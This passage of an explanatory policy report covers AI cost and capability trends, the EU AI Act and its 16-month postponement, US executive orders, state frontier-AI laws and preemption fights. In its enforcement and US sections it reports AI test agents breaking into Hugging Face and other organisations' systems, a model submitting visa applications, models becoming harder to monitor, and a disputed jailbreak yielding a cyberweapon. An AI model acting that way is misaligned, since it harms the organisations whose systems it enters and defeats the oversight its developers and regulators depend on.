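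Prices have moved about as quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do it for four hundredths of a cent. The EU postponed some duties in the AI Act by 16 months, and at the average rate the price falls in that time by a factor of

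13^(16/12) ≈ 31

A task that cost $31 at the start of the 16-month postponement would cost about $1 at the end. That estimate uses an average rate for new and older abilities. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a summary of Epoch AI's full study, says the price falls by 66% a quarter when models first reach a given score, but by 32% a quarter two years later. At the slower rate, the price would fall only about 8-fold in 16 months. A postponement therefore matters more for new abilities than for older ones.

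### What the growth figures say about harm

Critics doubt that the time horizon measures useful ability, let alone danger. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR warned in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. But an error that makes every horizon too long by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that such errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

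More seriously, the trend may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would suggest. METR also found weak spots in its November update. When models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. Slower growth would shrink the numbers in the table but would not close the gap, because even if task length doubled only once a year, it would grow tenfold in 40 months.

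The harm AI does can grow faster or slower than its abilities. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate even if its abilities never improve. Better hacking skills help a network's defenders as well as its attackers. A 31-fold fall in price matters a great deal to a fraudster who sends millions of messages, but little to an intelligence agency that could already afford the old price.

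How quickly abilities spread is a better guide to how much time a legislature has. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the most advanced models. Legislators might notice a dangerous ability when only a few companies offer it, and adopt a law three years later that makes those companies refuse harmful requests. By then, people may have been running models with the same ability at home for two years.

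### Is slow law the real problem?

Dickinson mainly argues that courts can deal with most new technology under the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm. Someone who uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner commits fraud, whether or not any statute mentions chatbots. Bennett Moses, who did much to classify the difficulties new technology causes for the law, thinks people exaggerate them. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), she cites a Massachusetts court that had to decide whether a name typed at the end of an email was a signature. The court had little trouble because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams.

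Relying on general law makes sense for familiar harms, but it mostly works after somebody has been hurt. The victim has to show what caused the loss and often what the developer should have done differently, while the developer holds the evidence. The culprit may be an anonymous user abroad with a downloaded model. The threat of damages also does little to restrain a small company whose model could cause losses far beyond what it owns. People who want special rules for frontier models mostly worry about these rare, very large harms, for which a lawsuit afterwards is a poor remedy.

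Dickinson also sees slow lawmaking as a protection. Novels, comic books and video games once caused public alarm, and lawmakers who act on such alarm have to guess where a technology is going. An early rule may write a short-lived design into law, and large companies can shape it to keep out smaller rivals. The EU's compute threshold shows that lawmakers risk guessing wrong.

But old rules stay in force while legislators wait, and they may be bad. In 1842, for example, a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker accepted the risks of the job, partly because workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Inventors later developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the companies could install, but the companies had little reason to pay for them because the law left workers with most of the cost of accidents. In 1890 only about one in six new freight cars had train brakes,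 and Congress did not require safety equipment until 1893. Waiting makes sense when a bad rule would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent. Legislators can make it less risky to act early by making rules easier to undo, for example with an expiry date.

Governments could also probably move faster than they do. The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models three days after their launch, while Congress had well over a hundred AI bills to choose from but had passed no statute on frontier AI by December 2026. The EU had a law and chose to postpone parts of it. Much of this delay comes from disagreement, which faster procedures would not remove.

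However, speed and political will are hard to separate. Voters and legislators tend to demand action once they can see the harm. By then, in Collingridge's account, change has become expensive and the companies that would pay for it have the most reason to resist. In three days, a determined government can order a company to cut off access to a model, but it can't train inspectors or agree on how to test the next model.

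## What does the EU's AI Act require, and why were its deadlines moved?

The EU chose to write tests and hire inspectors before most of the harm from AI was clear. But on 24 July 2026, it published an amendment that postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. They had been due to apply nine days later.

### How ChatGPT changed the draft

The Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal on EU product-safety law, which regulates goods such as lifts and medical devices according to their purpose. The proposal likewise based an AI system's risk level on the purpose its maker intended. This works for software that reads X-rays, but it works badly for a model that can sort job applications, write malware or help with homework, because the maker doesn't know which of these a customer will want.

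The member states had noticed the problem before ChatGPT's release, but the position they adopted six days after it, on 6 December 2022, left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties for the companies that make such models. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted these duties and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. In December the negotiators agreed on a new chapter with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable, and left the technical detail to a code of practice. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages until August 2027.

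### Four levels of risk

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring and predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime. An employer, for example, may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons such as checking whether a pilot is tired.

Police may not use live facial recognition in public places either, but member states can allow it for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use first. The European Commission's Q&A *Scope and objectives* says the rules are strict because these systems scan large crowds. A system that wrongly flags 0.1% of people would flag about 100 innocent people a day at a station with 100,000 daily passengers. The Act does not regulate the use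 of facial recognition to unlock a phone.

High-risk systems are legal, but most of the Act's duties apply to them. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used for a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including education, employment, credit and policing. A company that sells software for filtering job applications must manage the software's risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Before selling the software, the company must show that it meets these requirements, in some cases to an independent assessor, and register it in a public database. An employer that buys the software must have a competent person oversee it, and must tell applicants that it is using AI to help decide about them.

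For chatbots and generated images, the main duty is disclosure. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. Most other AI, such as spam filters, poses minimal risk, and the Act adds no new duties for it.

Foreign companies that sell in the EU have the same duties. The Act does not cover systems made only for military or national security purposes, or research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The testing exemption became important in the summer of 2026.

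The law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. For large companies, the maximum is the higher of the two figures, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for breaking the rules on hiring software. For small companies, it is the lower figure, so one with a turnover of €100 million would pay at most €3 million for the same breach.

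### Duties for general-purpose models

The chapter on general-purpose models, added in response to ChatGPT, applies to the model itself, whatever people later use it for. Every provider must write technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits. It must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language.

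More duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. Officials can exempt a model above the threshold if it is not among the most advanced, and can add one below it for reasons such as its number of users. The provider must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its servers from theft and attack.

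It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies book computing power long in advance, so they can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* points out.

Developers that publish a model's weights under a free licence don't have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. If it does, they may have to address the risks before releasing it. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and many of those models will be out of use by then.

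### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote a code of practice to supply that detail, drawing on comments from about 1,000 participants. They finished it in July 2025, two months after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties began.

The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating which dangerous abilities it will test for, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. For each new model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, giving the test results and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.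 The company sets the level of acceptable risk itself, though the AI Office can challenge it.

The drafting of the code of practice caused a dispute over which risks companies had to assess. In March 2025, legislators who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They said they had never intended this. The final code requires signatories always to assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gives them more discretion over other risks.

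Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta now has to find another way to show that it meets the Act's duties, while signatories can use the code to do so. The AI Office may also take signatories' commitments into account when it sets a fine.

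### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before most of it had taken effect. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would begin 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other aids were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. A company planning a product would not have known when the rules would apply. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates.

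The negotiators disagreed about regulated products. The Parliament wanted AI in goods such as machines and medical devices to fall mainly under the existing laws for those goods. This dispute kept them from reaching a deal in late April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the August deadline left them little time. On 7 May they agreed to make the Parliament's change for machinery only. The Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

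| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks from generators already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
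| Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last longer for some systems than the table suggests. If a company lawfully sells a hiring program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major design changes. Developers update most AI products often, which limits the loophole, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

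The Council and the Parliament both added the new prohibition to the Commission's proposal in March 2026. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into Musk's platform X after sexualised images made with its Grok tool spread there (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The ban prevents companies from selling a system meant for making realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards. Companies may still develop models that can produce nude images. The ban applied about nine months after legislators took it up, so the EU can legislate fairly fast when its institutions agree.

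Other amendments reduced the burden on companies. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take steps that support this. The definition of a safety component became narrower, so software that only makes a machine more convenient to use doesn't count as high-risk. Medium-sized companies got some of the relief that small ones already had, including the lower cap on fines.

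### Why the EU postponed the rules

Officially, the deadlines were moved because the technical standards were late. The preamble to the amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), also cites member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment procedures. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems, and they missed their August 2025 deadline. Without a standard, a small company has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means, and then persuade a regulator that it guessed correctly.

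This explanation fits most of the facts, but not all of them. The general-purpose duties started on time without a formal standard, because the EU used a code of practice instead. Legislators chose fixed dates, so the high-risk duties will begin in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. Late standards also can't explain why legislators relaxed the duty to train staff.

Lobbying and worry about competitiveness help explain the rest. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out within days. Virkkunen also opposed a delay, while insisting that standards and national authorities be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness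 had shaped the Commission's programme, called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Commission changed its position after both the campaign and the missed deadline, so the order of events doesn't show which mattered more. The late standards gave officials a reason they could defend in public, and the campaign probably made them more willing to use it.

The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its digital rules, but this was probably not the main cause of the delay. Nearly all the companies that make frontier models are American, yet their duties stayed the same and the Commission gained its enforcement powers over them on schedule. The pressure may still have added to the case for delay, because American companies also sell high-risk systems.

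Defenders of the amendment argue that it gives companies time to comply properly without lowering the level of protection. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups called the Commission's wider package of digital amendments the greatest retreat on digital rights in the EU's history. The critics have a good point about the high-risk rules, because people whom software wrongly turns down for a job or a loan will wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards, and may never get them against older versions of the software. They can still use data protection and discrimination law, but only if they find out that the software treated them unfairly. The defenders are right that starting on time would have produced a lot of paperwork of uncertain value. Legislators could have met both concerns better by keeping the duties that need no technical standard, such as registering systems and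 telling people about them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand information about a model and access to it, to order its provider to reduce risks or to restrict or withdraw the model, and to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with providers the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where discussions aren't enough. The amendment also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

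The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. More than 30 companies had to explain how they respected copyright and supply summaries of their training data. They had neither published these summaries nor taken part in the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office also asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Such requests come before any formal investigation.

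The hardest case began in July, before the powers took effect, when OpenAI disclosed that its test models had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They later handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the office's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on models escaping control.

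Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission had answered much of this objection a year earlier in its guidance on general-purpose models. It pointed out that the Act expressly obliges providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and that a model with systemic risk can count as being on the market once its developer uses it in its own systems, even internally. Only the EU's courts can settle the question, but the Commission's reading seems stronger for a model that a company intends to sell, since a duty to control risks from development would otherwise mean very little. It is weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory.

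In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, Uuk writes. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or any order to withdraw a model, though four months is a short time for such a case. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

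The AI Office must also be able to check the answers it gets. It employs more than 140 people, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. In an open letter that autumn, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify how much computing power a developer has used and whether its test results are right.

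## How did the United States come to review AI models without a federal AI law?

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market, seven weeks before the EU's AI Office gained the legal power to do the same. The US government had no federal AI law to rely on. President Trump had repealed the main executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration had spent much of the time since trying to stop states from writing their own rules.

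### From Biden's order to Trump's Action Plan

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, had to tell the government how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found. They didn't need permission to release a model. The Center for American Progress counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud providers, and considers both small compared with what the Trump administration has since put together.

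Government testing was voluntary under Biden too. The AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier developers and had no provision for informing the public about the tests.

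Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the duty to report, but he kept the testing body and staff who knew how to examine a model. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Most recommendations in the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, concerned removing rules, building data centres and selling American AI abroad, but they also included having CAISI work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

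The plan also recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funding. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an industry group.

### What the states require

California's governor signed SB 53, the first American state law on frontier models, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within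 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The company may not punish employees who report dangers.

California does not require state approval before a company releases a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. The EU can fine the same company up to 3% of its revenue.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates a state office to oversee them and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

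Colorado's 2024 law dealt with discrimination and was closer to the EU's rules for high-risk systems. It required developers and users of AI that helps make decisions about jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care to prevent unfair treatment, and employers had to assess their systems' effects. Before it took effect, legislators postponed it, xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that no court had ruled on the lawsuits by then. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many of the testing requirements.

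### The attempt to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by statute. A federal agency can do so only within the powers Congress has given it, and a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

Supporters of preemption first tried to block state AI laws through Congress, with a 10-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

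Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, telling reporters that developers who need approvals should "come to one source" instead of 50 states. The order could not cancel state AI laws, so it used lawsuits and federal funding against them. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes what each agency was told to do. The attorney general had to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" laws and make states with those laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The White House had to draft a federal law, which could not override state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

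In its most inventive instruction, the order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to explain how the federal ban on deceiving customers could override state AI rules. Suppose a state punishes employers whose AI systems reject too many applicants from one group, and a developer adjusts its system's scores to help employers avoid the penalty. Under this theory, if the original scores were "truthful", the adjusted ones deceive the employer. The state would then be requiring what federal law forbids, so its rule would have to give way. On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement along these lines.

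EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if it had that authority, the theory would hardly affect the frontier laws in California and New York, because they require companies to publish plans and report incidents, neither of which changes a model's answers. The administration would have to challenge those laws on other grounds, for example by arguing that forced disclosure violates companies' freedom of speech.

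Political pressure achieved more in some states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill with the same compute threshold and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents as California's law. It passed a House committee without opposition. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which did not pass the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that spring, although the industry group CCIA had asked for a veto.

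### Where preemption stands in December 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a blueprint for a federal law, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists its main topics as children, local communities, creators, free speech, innovation and the workforce. Officials drew up that list a few weeks before Mythos, and it does not include testing frontier models.

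In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted state AI laws for three years. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the bill would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. It included rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models, but a safety group told Roll Call that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

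*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI" at a debate. METR's two estimates of how fast AI's time horizon doubles support this. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 47-fold at the slower rate and about 330-fold at the faster one.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules that protect minors, general laws, and rules for companies that only use AI.

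On 19 November Trahan proposed a major change, "floor preemption", under which a federal rule would override weaker state rules but not stricter ones. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York required a report within 72 hours. The July bill could block a new state rule that was stricter than the federal one, but under floor preemption New York's 72-hour deadline would stand. Floor preemption is harder to apply when a state law is stricter on one point and looser on another, because somebody has to decide whether the state law protects people better overall.

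The industry wants a single standard, which a federal minimum would not provide. CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, so the figure is weak evidence. The burden on frontier developers is also smaller than the number of state bills suggests. The California and New York laws and Utah's failed bill contain much the same duties, and one safety plan could probably satisfy most of them. Companies that sell hiring software or chatbots for children face more varied rules and have a better case for a single standard.

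The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and their majorities take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. But Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In early December 2026, state AI laws remained in force, and neither Congress nor a court had accepted the administration's case against them.

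### Mythos and the order of 2 June

While this dispute went on, a new model changed what the administration wanted from developers. In April 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so have had zero days to fix. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model to find and repair such flaws before attackers found them.

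Officials were already considering whether to review new models before their release. An early draft order would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft would have given the government access to each model for 90 days, and Trump rejected it in May out of concern for innovation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) cites reports that David Sacks, an investor who had recently left the post of White House AI adviser, helped persuade the president to wait. Sacks dropped his objection when the period was cut to 30 days.

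Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set out a review process that is voluntary at every step. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

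The order classifies models by ability, while the EU and California classify them by training compute, so the order can in principle cover a small but dangerous model. However, the only ability that counts is hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days end with release to trusted partners, though many news reports described the period as a review before public release. It adds that the order doesn't define these partners or limit how long they can have the model to themselves. A developer and the government could agree never to release a model publicly. The article predicts that large companies will welcome such a system, because they can become trusted partners while smaller rivals wait for access.

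The government also had to find people to do the work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies in charge of designing the process, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center.

### Eighteen days offline

The agencies had two months to design the framework. Ten days in, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of the model, and Mythos was the same model with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of users. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular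 frontier model.

The two sides disagreed about a "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares their accounts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that someone could get past Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls when the company refused. A senior official told a Fox Business reporter that Anthropic had been reckless.

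Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic added that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

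Outsiders can't settle this without the technical evidence. The two sides had already clashed in February, when the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities, which makes a purely technical motive harder to believe. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company.

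Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access to Fable returned the next day.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release on 26 June "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI did so on 9 July, after talks with the government.

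The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when the White House invited them to a briefing, people familiar with the plans told Semafor. The text was still secret by mid-October.

Pressure for a public response grew over the summer because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", responded with a promise by the industry to police itself.

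### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. Each also promised an internal team to check these controls, an outside auditor and a review by independent board members. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that Trump told federal agencies on the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

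Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. According to media accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. The force took its first "action" within days, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

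The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the force met the six signatories. Elon Musk's SpaceX was now listed as a signatory in place of xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that checks the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
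| A public schedule for introducing technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls, already in force | January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent board members on compliance (an aim only) | January 2027 |

The dates make the promises easier to check, since it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. They also fall before the audits that Illinois requires, which begin in 2028. But the audits themselves have no deadline, and each company hires its own auditor. The White House has not described a penalty for missing a deadline, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing in the October announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord.

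### Is this licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress argues that the president has taken control of frontier model releases without a statute. It says the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The White House denies that companies need its approval. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios shortly before GPT-5.6's general release (*Scoop*, 2026). The official added that companies alone decide when to release their models, and that the 2 June order bars mandatory licensing.

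The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but it doesn't prohibit one under another law. It also preserves agencies' existing legal powers and gives nobody rights to enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence ten days later without violating the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on the disclaimer to stop it.

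Under an ordinary licensing law, nobody may sell a product without permission, and an applicant who meets published criteria can expect to get it. American developers have no general duty to ask for permission and no published criteria to meet. A company may still have good reason to do what officials ask. Suppose a forced shutdown would hurt a developer five times as much as a short delay. The developer will accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 20% chance of a shutdown. Before 12 June, most companies would have put that chance close to zero. Afterwards, a company would take the risk into account even if officials made no threat.

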